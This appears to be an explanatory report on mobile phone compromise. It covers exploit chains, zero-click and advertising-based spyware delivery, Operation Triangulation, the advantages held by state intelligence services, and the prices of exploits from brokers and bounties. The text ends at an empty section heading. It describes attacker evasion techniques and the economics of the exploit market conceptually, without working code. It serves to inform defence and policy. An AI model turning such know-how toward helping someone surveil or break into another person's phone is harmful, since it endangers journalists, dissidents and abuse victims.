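# State intelligence services, ordinary users and the cost of compromising a phone

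## How is a phone broken into, and by whom?

A smartphone holds its owner's messages, photographs, bank logins and a record of their movements, and carries a microphone and cameras wherever the owner goes. Compromising a phone means gaining control of some or all of this without the owner's consent. Governments do it to spy on diplomats, journalists and dissidents, criminals to make money, and abusive partners to keep watch on someone close to them. Some attackers exploit a fault in the phone's software, which takes scarce skill and often a great deal of money. Others trick the owner or get hold of the phone itself, which almost anyone can do.

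Until recently, who was attacked also depended on the method. State-grade attacks targeted a small number of chosen people. An ordinary user (a phone owner with no security staff, special equipment or particular reason to expect a state's attention) mostly had to worry about fraud and theft.

### Flaws, exploits and the barriers inside a phone

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that could let someone do what the system should forbid. Many of those that matter on phones are mistakes in handling memory. For example, a program reads a malformed picture or web page and writes data where it should not. *Mobile Phones Threat Landscape Since 2015* (2025), a review of a decade of cases by France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, singles out the shared code that displays pictures and video, because that code has to handle so many formats. In 2020 Samsung patched a flaw that had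 been in one image format since 2014.

To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code that produces a definite result, such as making the program that opened a picture run the attacker's instructions. Whether the exploit works on a given phone depends on whether the maker has fixed the vulnerability and the owner has installed the fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability the maker has not yet fixed, because it does not know of it or has had no time to act, so even a fully updated phone is exposed. Once the fix is released, the vulnerability becomes an n-day, which attackers can still use against any device that has not been updated. The iPhone exploit kit Coruna relied on n-days. According to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026), some had been used as zero-days in earlier campaigns, and Apple had patched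 all of them by the time Google saw the kit in use, but the kit still threatened phones running older software.

One exploit is seldom enough to take over a phone, because phones are designed to keep their parts isolated from one another. An attacker who uses a web page first needs a flaw in the browser, which lets them run their own code inside it. The operating system confines the browser to a sandbox, which blocks access to other apps' data and most of the phone's functions. Getting out of the sandbox usually takes another exploit. Beyond the sandbox is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps apps separate. Someone who controls the kernel can read nearly everything the owner can. An attack through a messaging app faces the same barriers, but starts with a flaw in that app instead of the browser.

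An exploit chain is a sequence of exploits that takes an attacker from first contact with a phone to full control of it. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) describe an Android chain that combined a flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that draws web pages, another in a graphics library from the chip maker Qualcomm, and a third in the driver for the same graphics chip. They counted 15 mobile zero-days in 2025, compared with 9 in 2024 and 17 in 2023, and they attribute part of the rebound to chains that needed three or more flaws. The count is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks. It also includes only flaws that somebody caught in use. Some attackers in 2025 needed only one flaw because they settled for access to a single app or service.

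Chains are also brittle. Phone makers add mitigations, built-in defences that make vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes one introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. When Apple's engineers tested old spyware chains against it, breaking one step was often enough to ruin the whole chain. Most of the remaining parts were then useless, and an attacker would have to start again with new bugs. Apple was judging its own product, but the same reasoning applies to any chain in which each step depends on the one before.

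### What the victim has to do

Attackers who have an exploit chain still need to get it onto the phone, and the ways of doing so differ in how much the victim has to do.

Attacks that use a link require the most from the victim. A text message, email or chat message persuades the victim to tap the link, and the page that opens carries the exploit. Security researchers call this a one-click attack. In a watering-hole attack, the attacker sends no message but plants the exploit on a website and waits for vulnerable visitors. This reaches everyone who visits the site, including many people whose phones the exploit cannot compromise.

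Attackers can use online advertising to choose which phones to infect. When an app or page shows a targeted ad, companies have usually just bid for the space in an auction, and the auction system sends the bidders details about the person and the device. In October 2026 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published what it called the first technical demonstration of spyware reaching real devices by this route, summarised in *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary*. The victims worked at the news network Al Jazeera, and the spyware came from Candiru, an Israeli company that sells to governments. According to The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab Traces Zero-Click Candiru Spyware Infections at Al Jazeera* (2026), each ad sent the device's advertising identifier and internet address to a server, which returned attack code only if the device belonged to a target. The ad itself was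 clean, so the ad networks had nothing harmful to detect.

The attackers targeted at least 45 Al Jazeera devices in 2024 and 2025. The only spyware the researchers recovered was a Windows program, and they never captured the exploit that let it in, so the case is stronger evidence about delivery than about phones. *Half-Click Attacks* (Parker, 2026) reports that the security company iVerify recorded an attack on an iPhone through an Instagram ad while the owner was scrolling. The payload was a variant of DarkSword, another leaked iPhone kit, and the likely aim was to steal cryptocurrency. This evidence is limited, because it concerns one person's phone and iVerify sells protection against such attacks. Even a careful person would have had no chance to refuse the attack. Parker calls the method "half-click" because the victim has to open something that shows ads, whereas Citizen Lab calls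 it zero-click.

In a zero-click attack in the strict sense, the victim does nothing. Phones process incoming messages and calls before anything appears on the screen, and a flaw in that processing is enough to start a chain of exploits. ANSSI notes that iMessage and WhatsApp are regular targets because most phones have them. In a 2024 campaign with the spyware Graphite, the attackers apparently added each victim to a WhatsApp group and sent a PDF file, which the phone processed automatically. Researchers have documented such chains since 2018, when they found them in use with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group.

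Zero-click flaws are hard to find, but a government can also reach a phone without the owner noticing by enlisting the telecoms operator. In a case ANSSI observed in 2020, a national customer of NSO Group, working inside its own country with the active help of an internet provider there, redirected traffic to malicious copies of legitimate websites. The operator's help removes the need for a tempting link or a rare messaging flaw, though the attacker still needs exploits for the phone itself. A government can get this help much more easily at home than abroad.

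### Routes that need no rare exploit

Much of what people want from someone else's phone can be obtained without defeating any of its security barriers. Anglano, who reviewed government and consumer spyware, identifies risky user behaviour and software flaws as the usual ways past a phone's defences.

Deception can give an attacker access to a victim's accounts without compromising the phone. In a SIM swap, a criminal poses as the victim to the mobile operator, obtains a new SIM card for the victim's number, and then receives the login codes that banks and other services send by text. Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp let a user link a second device to an account. ANSSI describes Russian-linked groups that tricked people into linking a device the attackers controlled, which let the attackers read the conversations. A scan of the victim's phone would find no trace of either attack.

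Malicious apps rely on the owner to install them. Many imitate well-known apps, and people download them from outside the official stores, a practice called sideloading. Google says that sideloaded Android apps contain 50 times more malware than those from its own Play Store. Jarnecki repeats this figure in *Combatting Cybercrime against Mobile Devices*, but Google has a commercial interest in the comparison. Official stores can also distribute malware. In 2022, the spying tool AhRat reached users through a Play Store update to an app that had been available, without malware, for about a year. Once installed, malicious apps often ask for the permissions meant for disabled users, which let an app read the screen and follow what the owner types.

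Physical access is the oldest way into a phone, and police forces use it heavily. In Iran, surveillance software called BouldSpy was found on at least 300 phones, most of them first infected near police stations and border crossings. Spyware may have been installed on Serbian activists' phones during police interviews, in some cases after someone watched them type their unlock codes. In January 2026 Citizen Lab reported that Jordan's security apparatus had used Cellebrite's forensic tools, which extract a phone's contents, on devices belonging to members of civil society. Thieves took around 80,000 phones in London in 2024, mostly for resale, though the National Crime Agency sees more of them also using banking apps on the phones to steal money.

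### Who attacks phones

The most capable attackers are states that build their own tools. ANSSI's examples are China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, where state services and a domestic industry develop phone attacks for the government, usually to avoid depending on foreigners. This takes a lot of money and staff. Chinese contractors supply the army's cyber units and two security ministries, and Chinese research teams show their skill in public. At a 2021 hacking contest, one of them ran its own code on a new iPhone 13 Pro after a single click. States with such abilities also use crude methods, because a well-equipped service has little reason to use a rare exploit chain where a fake message will do. Groups tied to Russia carried out the tricks with linked Signal accounts, and in 2024 malware from the criminal market appeared on the phones of apparent military personnel in Ukraine.

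States that cannot build these tools can buy them from spyware vendors, companies that sell phone surveillance tools, usually to governments. Some states that could build their own also buy, because a commercial product makes it harder to tell who is behind an attack. Exploit brokers supply the vendors by buying exploits from researchers and reselling them. ANSSI found that Pegasus arrived by link in some campaigns and by zero-click in others, depending on the customer's resources and the target's location. In 2025, for the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Their figures cover all kinds of technology, and the state groups put over half of their known zero-day effort into network equipment, so the vendors' share on phones is probably larger still.

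Hackers also work for private clients, though this trade is smaller. The Indian company BellTroX used simple tools and a large workforce to spy on companies for their competitors. The group behind its operations reportedly compromised more than 13,000 targets between 2013 and 2020.

Criminal groups want money and do not much care who it comes from. They send phishing messages in bulk, spread banking malware and steal handsets. Jarnecki's paper for the British think tank RUSI draws on a July 2025 meeting of 25 specialists, held with Google's support. The specialists ranked deception, malicious apps and theft as the main criminal threats to British phone owners and thought zero-days much less relevant. Apple similarly wrote in September 2025 that the only system-level attacks it had seen on iPhones came from commercial spyware, and as of November ANSSI had never handled a phone compromised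 for profit. Disclosures in 2026 that criminals had obtained Coruna and DarkSword made all three accounts out of date, though they still fairly describe the situation before the two kits spread.

Private individuals are the least skilled attackers and often the closest to the victim. They use stalkerware, an app that secretly passes on a phone's location, messages and calls, and that its sellers tend to market as parental control. Installing it generally takes a few minutes with the unlocked phone. An iPhone is harder, because the abuser needs the victim's iCloud password or must first remove the phone's built-in restrictions. The security company Kaspersky counted nearly 31,000 people targeted in 2023, but this is only one company's count and presumably too low.

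### What the owner can see

An ordinary user has almost no way to tell whether their phone has been broken into. The sandbox that hampers attackers also prevents security apps from looking inside other apps or the kernel. The best spyware runs only in the phone's working memory, leaves few traces and hides its traffic inside legitimate services. Restarting the phone removes this spyware, but the attacker can infect the phone again by the same route. Some spyware can fake a restart, so ANSSI advises switching the phone fully off and on.

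Few people run software that can detect an attack on their phone. Such software does exist, since iVerify's recorded the Instagram attack, so ANSSI's phrase "absence of detection solutions" is a little too strong. Without it, detection takes the kind of work done in the Al Jazeera investigation, where the network handed over its traffic logs and specialists matched them against servers they had linked to Candiru. A person at home has no such logs. For most people the only warning would come from the phone's maker. Citizen Lab treats Apple's threat notifications as high-confidence signs that someone has targeted the recipient with commercial spyware. Not receiving a notification is no evidence that a phone is clean.

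Updates are the main protection an owner can control, though only partly. They close n-days but not flaws the maker has yet to fix. They also stop when the maker ends support for a model, which happens early for some phones, and Jarnecki notes that people who pay a lot for mobile data put off downloading them. Someone with an old second-hand phone on a metered connection may remain vulnerable for years to flaws the maker has already fixed on newer models.

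## What do the best-funded intelligence services have that others lack?

Leading actors are the few states that can develop phone exploits themselves and run them at scale. Besides money, they have rare specialists, technical knowledge they keep secret for years, and powers over companies and people that no private attacker has. Other governments can buy finished spyware, which gets them into phones but leaves them dependent on a supplier. About 100 countries have bought hacking tools of some kind.

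The most detailed public example of top-tier work is Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky disclosed in June 2023.

### Operation Triangulation

Triangulation was a zero-click attack that began with an invisible iMessage. Kaspersky's *Operation Triangulation* describes a chain that used four zero-days and worked on both old and recent iPhones. The Stack reported that the chain had 14 steps, with two kernel exploits and 11,000 lines of code. At the end of the chain, the attackers installed an implant, a program controlled from a remote server. It could record through the microphone, track the phone's location, and copy saved passwords and messages.

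One of the four flaws was in the iPhone's chip. Schneier (2024), in *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days*, relays the explanation that on most devices an attacker who controls the kernel controls everything, but the iPhone's hardware protects parts of memory even from someone who has tampered with the kernel. The attackers got past that protection with a hardware feature that Apple had never publicly documented and that the phone's own firmware did not use. Kaspersky's researchers think engineers probably built it for testing or debugging, but could not explain how the attackers knew about it. The attackers may have spent a long time studying the chip, obtained internal documents or had help from an insider, and no public evidence favours one of these over the others. Even with the working attack in hand, Kaspersky's team needed extensive reverse engineering (working out how a product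 functions without its design documents), which Kaspersky (2023) called "challenging and time-consuming".

The campaign had been active since 2019, according to The Record's *Spyware attack chain used previously unknown iPhone hardware feature, report says*. That is a long time to keep access to a product whose maker is trying to shut attackers out. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki's *The History of iOS Exploits* lists new iPhone defences in both 2021 and 2022, so the attackers presumably had to repair or replace parts of their chain. Some of the implant's modules had code for versions of iOS that were common before 2015. Kaspersky, on its research site Securelist, interprets this as a sign that the code is old. If so, the team had been working on iPhones for years before the campaign that Kaspersky found. Estimates of the number of infected phones range from dozens to thousands, which suggests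 that nobody outside the operation knows the true figure.

The attackers put much of their effort into staying hidden. Twice during the infection, they collected information about the phone to judge whether it might belong to a security researcher, and they sent the next stage only to phones that passed. They wanted to avoid burning an exploit, or losing its value because someone detects its use and the maker fixes the flaw. They also deleted crash reports and traces of the original message, and they could set the microphone module to stop recording whenever the screen came on.

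The attackers were caught because they targeted Kaspersky's own staff. Early in 2023, the company's monitoring system detected unusual connections from iPhones on the Wi-Fi at its Moscow headquarters. The investigation, described on Securelist, took months even though Kaspersky specializes in finding malware and had the infected phones within reach. The forensic tools then available did not work on the newer phones, backups contained no trace of the exploits, and a first attempt to intercept the message failed. The investigators assumed that the attackers were listening, so they met in person with their phones in airplane mode, sometimes inside signal-blocking bags. They recovered the exploit chain piece by piece, waiting each time for the attackers to reinfect a phone.

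No one has proven who ran the operation. On the day of the disclosure, Russia's Federal Security Service accused US intelligence agencies of spying on diplomats' iPhones, according to SecurityWeek. BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature* notes that Russian officials offered no evidence. Apple denied the claims, and Kaspersky's Boris Larin said his company could not conclusively attribute the attack to any known group. The skill and expense point to a well-funded state or someone working for one, but they do not identify which.

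### Why few people can build an iPhone chain

Staff are the scarcest of the advantages behind an operation like this. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, who work for iVerify, divide the Coruna exploit kit into six stages. Its makers needed flaws in Safari, in a component outside the browser's sandbox and in the kernel, and had to defeat one protection in the browser and two in the kernel. DarkSword needed only four stages, because its makers found a way to reach the data without attacking the last two protections. A full chain usually takes a team, because someone who understands browsers well may know little about kernels and less about Apple's chips.

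Experience with other systems only partly carries over to iOS. Many important parts of iOS are closed source and change often. Apple also adds defences every year, many of them in hardware and found on no other platform. A flaw in iOS may look much like one in Windows or Android but is far harder to exploit.

Jailbreakers, hobbyists who broke Apple's restrictions on their own phones, used to publish their methods, and many of the best taught themselves while still at school. Apple's engineers used the published code to fix the flaws and strengthen the system. Between about 2018 and 2020, as the work became too much for one person, Apple and the companies that sell attacks started hiring the people who could do it. A researcher who finds a full exploit chain today can sell it for millions of dollars, so they have little reason to publish it.

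Linus Henze is the last person known to have found a full exploit chain alone and published it, at a security conference in 2022. Later jailbreaks have relied on flaws that attackers had already used, including some from Triangulation. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki sell protection for iPhones and want Apple to let security companies see more of the system, so they have reason to stress how exposed users are. Their account of the jailbreakers is easier to trust because anyone can check which exploits the public tools used, but it doesn't rule out that some people still work alone and sell their exploits privately.

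The shortage of specialists sustains itself because employers keep their techniques secret, which leaves beginners little to learn from, and few employers can afford to train someone from nothing. A government can offer high salaries immediately, but that mostly moves specialists from one employer to another. An intelligence service that hires only citizens who pass a security check has even fewer candidates. Unless AI can replace some of these specialists, a state starting from scratch should expect to spend years building a team.

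The best-funded services have secret techniques that take a long time to accumulate. A technique is a reusable way to get past a phone's defences and take control of it using a certain kind of flaw. Apple can fix one flaw and leave the technique intact, so a team that has the technique only needs to find another flaw of the same kind. A spyware vendor's customers can use its techniques without learning how they work.

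### What money buys quickly

A government with money but no specialists can still buy exploits. States and the companies that supply them are the main customers for zero-days, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services*. Spare exploits are valuable because one fix can disable a whole chain. If a kernel exploit is patched, a service with a second one in reserve can swap it in, while a service without one has to stop until it finds or buys another. Spares lose value even if unused, because phone makers keep finding flaws and adding defences, so a service has to keep spending to maintain its stock.

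Test laboratories are also fairly easy to set up. An exploit that works on one phone may crash another with a different chip or software version, and a crash wastes the attempt and may leave a record for an investigator. Attackers therefore need to test exploits on the models their targets carry. Android requires more testing than the iPhone because so many companies make Android phones. A state can easily buy the phones, but getting the right software on them is harder because Apple soon stops letting people install old versions of iOS. A laboratory that has kept iPhones on each version for years therefore has phones that a new laboratory cannot easily buy.

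Patience also depends partly on funding that arrives every year whatever the results. A criminal group has to earn back what it spends, but an intelligence service can pay people to study one chip for a year, or hold an exploit unused until the right person becomes a target. Triangulation's checks turned away phones that the attackers could have infected. That would have made little sense for someone paid per infected phone, but it made sense for a service that expected to use the same exploits for years.

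### Powers that come with being a state

Some advantages have little to do with technical skill. A government can order a company within its jurisdiction to hand over stored data, which may make it unnecessary to attack the phone. This power favours the countries where the large technology companies are based, because it works poorly on foreign companies with no local staff or assets. Even there, a company cannot hand over the contents of messages it cannot decrypt.

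An intelligence service can also use telecom networks most easily in its own country, as in the 2020 case of the NSO Group customer that enlisted a domestic internet provider. To do the same abroad, it has to break into a foreign operator or recruit someone inside it, then keep its access hidden. This can take years, and the operator can end the access within a day of discovering it.

Police and border guards can take a phone. In *Unmasking State-Sponsored Mobile Surveillance Malware from Russia, China, and North Korea*, Schmittle, Islamoglu and Balaam cite reports of Chinese police, border and immigration officials confiscating devices. Where officials can't do this, an intelligence service may have an agent, someone who secretly works for it. An agent close to the target might borrow the phone or watch its owner type the unlock code, and one inside a technology company might pass on internal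 documents. Recruiting someone in the right place is slow and puts that person in danger.

Intelligence officers acting on orders are immune from prosecution at home, so they can work openly in an office, with colleagues and a pension, though foreign courts may still charge them. Criminals who attack phones have to hide their identities and payments, and they risk arrest when they travel. Some states extend a version of this protection to criminals. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told a committee of the UK Parliament that many ransomware groups operate from countries that shelter them without necessarily directing them. Poorer states can also offer this protection, and it costs a government almost nothing to grant.

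Even so, Schmittle and colleagues found that Russian, Chinese and North Korean groups relied heavily on deception. One North Korean group broke into victims' Google accounts and then used a legitimate testing feature of the Play Store to put spyware on their phones. However, the evidence overrepresents crude attacks because researchers are more likely to catch them, so an operation as careful as Triangulation may never appear in such a survey.

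### States that buy

According to Chatham House's *Principles for state approaches to commercial cyber* (2024), many countries buy intrusion tools instead of developing and maintaining their own. SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said around 100 nations had bought commercial intrusion software. The NCSC's figure for 2023 was 80.

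The figure does not show that 100 countries can hack phones, though people sometimes read it that way. "Cyber intrusion software" also covers tools for attacking computers and networks, although phone spyware such as Pegasus is a prominent part of the market. The earlier number counted purchases over a decade, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. If the agency counted the same way in 2026, the total could only rise, because it would still include any buyers whose contracts had lapsed. The figure also doesn't measure how many people each country attacks, or how well.

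A count of this kind measures access to tools, not the ability to make them. *From the cyber proliferation threat all the way to Pall Mall*, by Annabel W, describes how NCSC analysts in 2023 considered whether to judge capability by a product's sophistication, by how well it did what the buyer needed, or by how many actors could get hold of it. They decided that all three mattered.

The best-funded intelligence services can build their own tools, keep the best ones to themselves and decide when to risk them. Services that buy their tools depend on the vendor. If Apple fixes a flaw, the buyer has to wait for the vendor to repair the product, and if the vendor goes bankrupt or falls under sanctions, the buyer may lose access altogether. Customers of one vendor may also use the same exploits, so a careless operation in one country can expose an exploit that another country was relying on.

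The gap between the best-funded services and the others is much smaller when the target lives in the service's own country. A government that buys spyware already has its own police, border guards, courts and telecom operators, and the spyware adds the one thing it lacked, a way to break into phones. A journalist living there faces much the same risk whether the government wrote the exploit or bought it. The best-funded services have the clearest advantage against well-defended people abroad, where the attacker has to stay unnoticed for years.

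### Mossad or not Mossad

In *This World of Ours* (2014), the computer scientist James Mickens, then at Microsoft, offered a simpler way to classify attackers, joking that "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", referring to Israel's foreign intelligence service. He suggested that a good password and some care with suspicious emails will probably be enough against anyone except Mossad, which nothing will stop. He joked that if encryption got in Mossad's way, it would replace your phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium.

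Mickens's joke is right that a service with many routes to a target can go around any single defence. Someone who secures their phone perfectly may still have an assistant an agent can recruit, or may have to cross a border. The joke is also right that in 2014 most people had far more to gain from better passwords than from worrying about exotic attacks. Mickens was mainly complaining about researchers who preferred the exotic ones.

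Buyers of commercial spyware fit neither "Mossad" nor "not-Mossad". According to the IET, a British engineering institution, the NCSC said in 2023 that some commercial products were as effective as tools that states had developed, and that attackers were using surveillance software against thousands of people each year. The advice for "not-Mossad" fails here because a strong password does not stop a zero-click attack. But a buyer has only the exploits its vendor supplies, and these may not work on a phone with the latest software. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki have worked with people who had been infected by Pegasus as many as three times and still had outdated iPhones and four-digit passcodes.

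Even when a state runs its own operations, its targets may be able to defend themselves. In September 2026 Britain and its allies exposed spyware that Iranian state actors had used against dissidents, activists and journalists. NCSC's *UK and allies expose spyware used by Iranian state actors* came with advice to help people at risk detect and counter the spyware, which would be pointless if every state were as unstoppable as Mickens's Mossad. Triangulation is closer to that description. The Kaspersky employees worked in security and still could not protect their phones, though their company eventually exposed the operation and got the flaws fixed.

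Mickens also assumed that people could tell which kind of opponent they had. That was reasonable when few governments could break into phones and those few mostly targeted officials, dissidents and reporters. According to SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks*, the NCSC now warns that the targets of commercial spyware include bankers and wealthy executives, many of whom would have had no reason to think a foreign state was interested in their phones.

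## What does a working phone exploit cost?

Advertised prices for a full iPhone exploit chain run from $17,000 to $20 million. Most available figures are offers or asking prices, and few come from completed sales. The best evidence of price is a sale that a court, a government or a well-sourced news investigation has confirmed. Bounties, the rewards phone makers pay researchers for reporting flaws, are the next best evidence because the makers publish their terms and have a record of paying. Brokers' public offers are weaker evidence, and anonymous listings on criminal forums are weaker still.

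### Confirmed sales

In 2016 the FBI paid Azimuth Security, an Australian company, $900,000 for an exploit chain that got past the passcode on an iPhone 5C used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI had gone to court to make Apple unlock the phone. The Washington Post identified Azimuth as the seller in 2021. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) includes the sale among about 150 prices that AI research agents collected from court records, leaks and press reports. The collection is second-hand and a few of its entries look wrong, but unlike most reporting on this market, it separates sales from offers.

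The $900,000 is a poor guide to the price of a remote attack. The FBI already had the phone, an old model, and badly wanted that particular one opened. A zero-click chain for a current iPhone has to do much more.

Other confirmed sales are older or cover less. In 2012 an intermediary known as the Grugq sold an iPhone exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000 and kept 15% as commission. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller described selling an exploit for Linux, a computer operating system. One US agency offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version, then paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000 for it.

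The most recent confirmed sale was by Peter Williams, formerly general manager of a US defence contractor, who admitted selling eight stolen exploit components to the Russian broker Operation Zero (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). He received $1.3 million, or about $162,000 for each component. *Confirmed Historical Prices* compares this average with the broker's headline offer of $20 million and finds a 124-fold gap between advertised and real prices. This overstates the gap, because the $20 million was for a complete chain and Williams sold components. He had also paid nothing to develop them and, because they were stolen, couldn't openly look for a better buyer.

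### What phone makers pay

In October 2025, Apple doubled its top bounty to $2 million, for a zero-click chain that achieves what commercial spyware does (Apple, 2025). It also raised the maximum for a one-click chain from $250,000 to $1 million, and the maximum for an attack that requires physical access to a locked phone from $250,000 to $500,000. Apple adds a 50% bonus for flaws in test versions of its software and a 100% bonus for defeating Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts features attackers often use. Together, the bonuses would bring the top award to $5 million, though Apple put the maximum slightly above that.

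Few researchers earn close to these sums. Apple had paid over $35 million to more than 800 people since 2020, an average of roughly $44,000, and the largest individual rewards it mentioned were $500,000. Only the first complete report of a flaw qualifies, so a researcher can spend months on an exploit chain and earn nothing because someone else reported part of it first.

Apple may no longer offer the $2 million. In August, d'Antoine (2026) wrote in *Introducing the Half-Day* that Apple had recently announced a pause in its bounty programme. She runs Margin Research, a company that works on exploits, and should know the market, but the pause remains unconfirmed. Apple's June 2026 guidelines still offered the bonuses.

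ForkLog's *The zero-day market* reports that Google's largest reward as of 2022 was $605,000, for a chain of five Android flaws. Hacking contests pay less. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to the makers, offered $300,000 at its October 2026 contest for a remote attack on an iPhone 17 or Google Pixel 10, but only $50,000 for an attack on a Samsung Galaxy S26.

### What brokers advertise

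Brokers publish prices to attract researchers. Zerodium, a US broker, issued the first full price list in 2015, and advertised maximums have risen steeply since. The table draws on *Confirmed Historical Prices*. SecurityWeek and CERT-EU (2019), the security team of the EU institutions, reported the 2015 and September 2019 lists when they came out.

| Date | Broker | Highest advertised payment for a phone |
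|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 (iPhone) |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million (iPhone) |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million (iPhone or Android, zero-click) |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million (iPhone or Android, zero-click) |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2.5 million (Android, zero-click) |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million (iPhone or Android) |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million (iPhone, zero-click); $9 million (zero-click by text message) |

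Zerodium's offer has lapsed. The company appears to have closed in early 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Firm Offers $4 Million for Telegram Exploits*. Its social media posts disappeared, and its website shrank to a single page showing an encryption key.

Crowdfense, a broker based in Dubai, was still buying in spring 2026. On 4 April, its own page listed offers of $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-click chain and $5 million for Android, according to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*. ForkLog found the same maximums at about that time. The highest phone price in TrendAI's copy is $7 million, so Crowdfense may have dropped the $9 million offer that SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reported in 2024.

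Operation Zero's $20 million is the most famous and least reliable of the three figures. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* described a hundredfold increase from $200,000. The broker's post, which Security Affairs reproduced, offered "From $200,000 up to $20,000,000" for anything from one exploit to a full chain, which reads more naturally as a price range than as an increase. CPO Magazine suggested the broker may never have intended to pay anywhere near the maximum.

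It is unclear whether Operation Zero still makes this offer. *Confirmed Historical Prices* records a cut to $2.5 million in August 2025, but it cites a news story whose headline is about a new start-up offering $20 million. The United States put sanctions on Operation Zero in February 2026, which makes selling to it legally dangerous for many researchers.

Even when an offer is genuine, the advertised price is a maximum. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, a 2022 study by Dellago, Simpson and Woods found that brokers pay 30 to 70% of their advertised maximums. At those rates, Crowdfense would pay between $2.1 million and $4.9 million for an exploit it lists at up to $7 million. Operation Zero's founder, Sergey Zelenyuk, said in 2023 that his competitors probably paid more than their outdated lists showed, but he had an obvious interest in making his own company's $20 million offer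 look normal.

Brokers say they have paid large sums. Zerodium said one team had won a $1 million prize in 2015 for a remote iPhone attack, and Crowdfense said in 2018 that it had paid out more than $5 million.

### The $17,000 iPhone chain

In April 2026 an anonymous seller advertised a complete iPhone exploit chain for $17,000 to a single buyer, or $900 to $3,000 each to buyers willing to share it. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records the seller's claim that the chain worked 95% of the time on iOS 26.4.1, on every generation of iPhone chip from the A12 to the A19. The claim covers the iPhone 17, whose Memory Integrity Enforcement defence broke older spyware chains in Apple's tests.

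A seller who really had this chain was giving up a lot of money, since Crowdfense was offering about 400 times as much that month. The seller might accept less because the chain was stolen or because they didn't trust a broker with their identity, but Williams, who had stolen what he sold, still got nearly ten times $17,000 for each component. The cheaper option makes even less sense, because every additional buyer makes it more likely that someone will detect the chain and Apple will fix the flaws. A scam, or old exploits under a new label, would explain the price better.

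In another listing, from June 2026, a seller asked $50,000 for a single Android exploit that gives full control to an attacker who can already run code on the phone. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0day exploit LPE for Android* (2026) puts the traditional broker price for such a component at $100,000 to $500,000. The $50,000 price is more believable than the $17,000 one, but just as unverified.

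Phones seem to be a small part of this trade. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of zero-day listings on underground forums from January to October 2026. Exploits for Microsoft products made up 32% of the listings and exploits for the website software WordPress 15%, while phones were not among the leading targets. Sellers claimed in only a quarter of cases that their exploits worked on current software. The count would not include private deals.

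### What the money buys

Two prices may differ because they are for different things. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) distinguishes a flaw, a working exploit for one step, a full exploit chain, and access to a person's data. Leaked documents from the Chinese contractor i-Soon show government customers paying $10,000 to $75,000 for access to one email inbox. Those customers were buying the contents of the inbox and left the method of getting in to i-Soon.

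The price of an exploit chain has to cover the search for flaws, including searches that found nothing, and the work of turning the flaws into exploits that work together. It also depends on the chain's reliability, which a broker checks before paying. In 2018 the broker Crowdfense said it reviewed each submission with the researcher, agreed a contract and tested the code, according to Help Net Security's *Crowdfense launches Vulnerability Research Hub for top security researchers*.

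Upkeep can cost more than the original work, because any update may break the exploit chain. Ellis argues that on the best-defended phones, upkeep overtakes the combined cost of discovery and development within 12 to 18 months. He gives the hypothetical example of a chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, or $2.4 million to $3.6 million over that period. Real maintenance budgets are secret.

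Buyers pay more for exclusive access to an exploit because each additional customer might expose it. In 2024, one forum seller asked half a bitcoin for an exploit against a brand of business firewall, or one bitcoin to sell it to nobody else. Buyers also pay researchers to keep the flaw secret, since reporting it to the manufacturer or describing it in a conference talk would make the exploit worthless.

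Maor Shwartz, a former broker, described paying part of the price after about two weeks of testing and the rest over three to six months. If the maker fixes the flaw in the meantime, the buyer can presumably stop paying, so the seller shares the risk. Shwartz's company took a commission of 15 to 17%.

### Why a broker can outbid Apple

Apple buys a flaw to fix it, while a broker's customer buys the use of it for as long as it stays secret, which might be years. A government may find that cheaper and safer than recruiting an agent close to the target. Where the contract allows, a broker can recover its money by selling the same exploit to several customers, which Apple can't do. Apple would also have to pay for every chain that qualified, whereas a broker can stop buying once its customers have enough.

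TrendAI calculates that Crowdfense offers 20 to 40 times as much for a phone chain as hacking contests do, but contest prizes are a low benchmark. Crowdfense's offer of $5 million to $7 million is only 2.5 to 3.5 times Apple's basic bounty of $2 million. If brokers actually pay 30 to 70% of their maximums, a seller might receive $1.5 million to $4.9 million, roughly the same range as Apple's bounty with bonuses. Apple also lets researchers take public credit and does not ask them to maintain the exploit afterwards. A researcher who cannot earn the bonuses, or whose chain works only on older phones, has more reason to choose a broker.

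### Price and development cost

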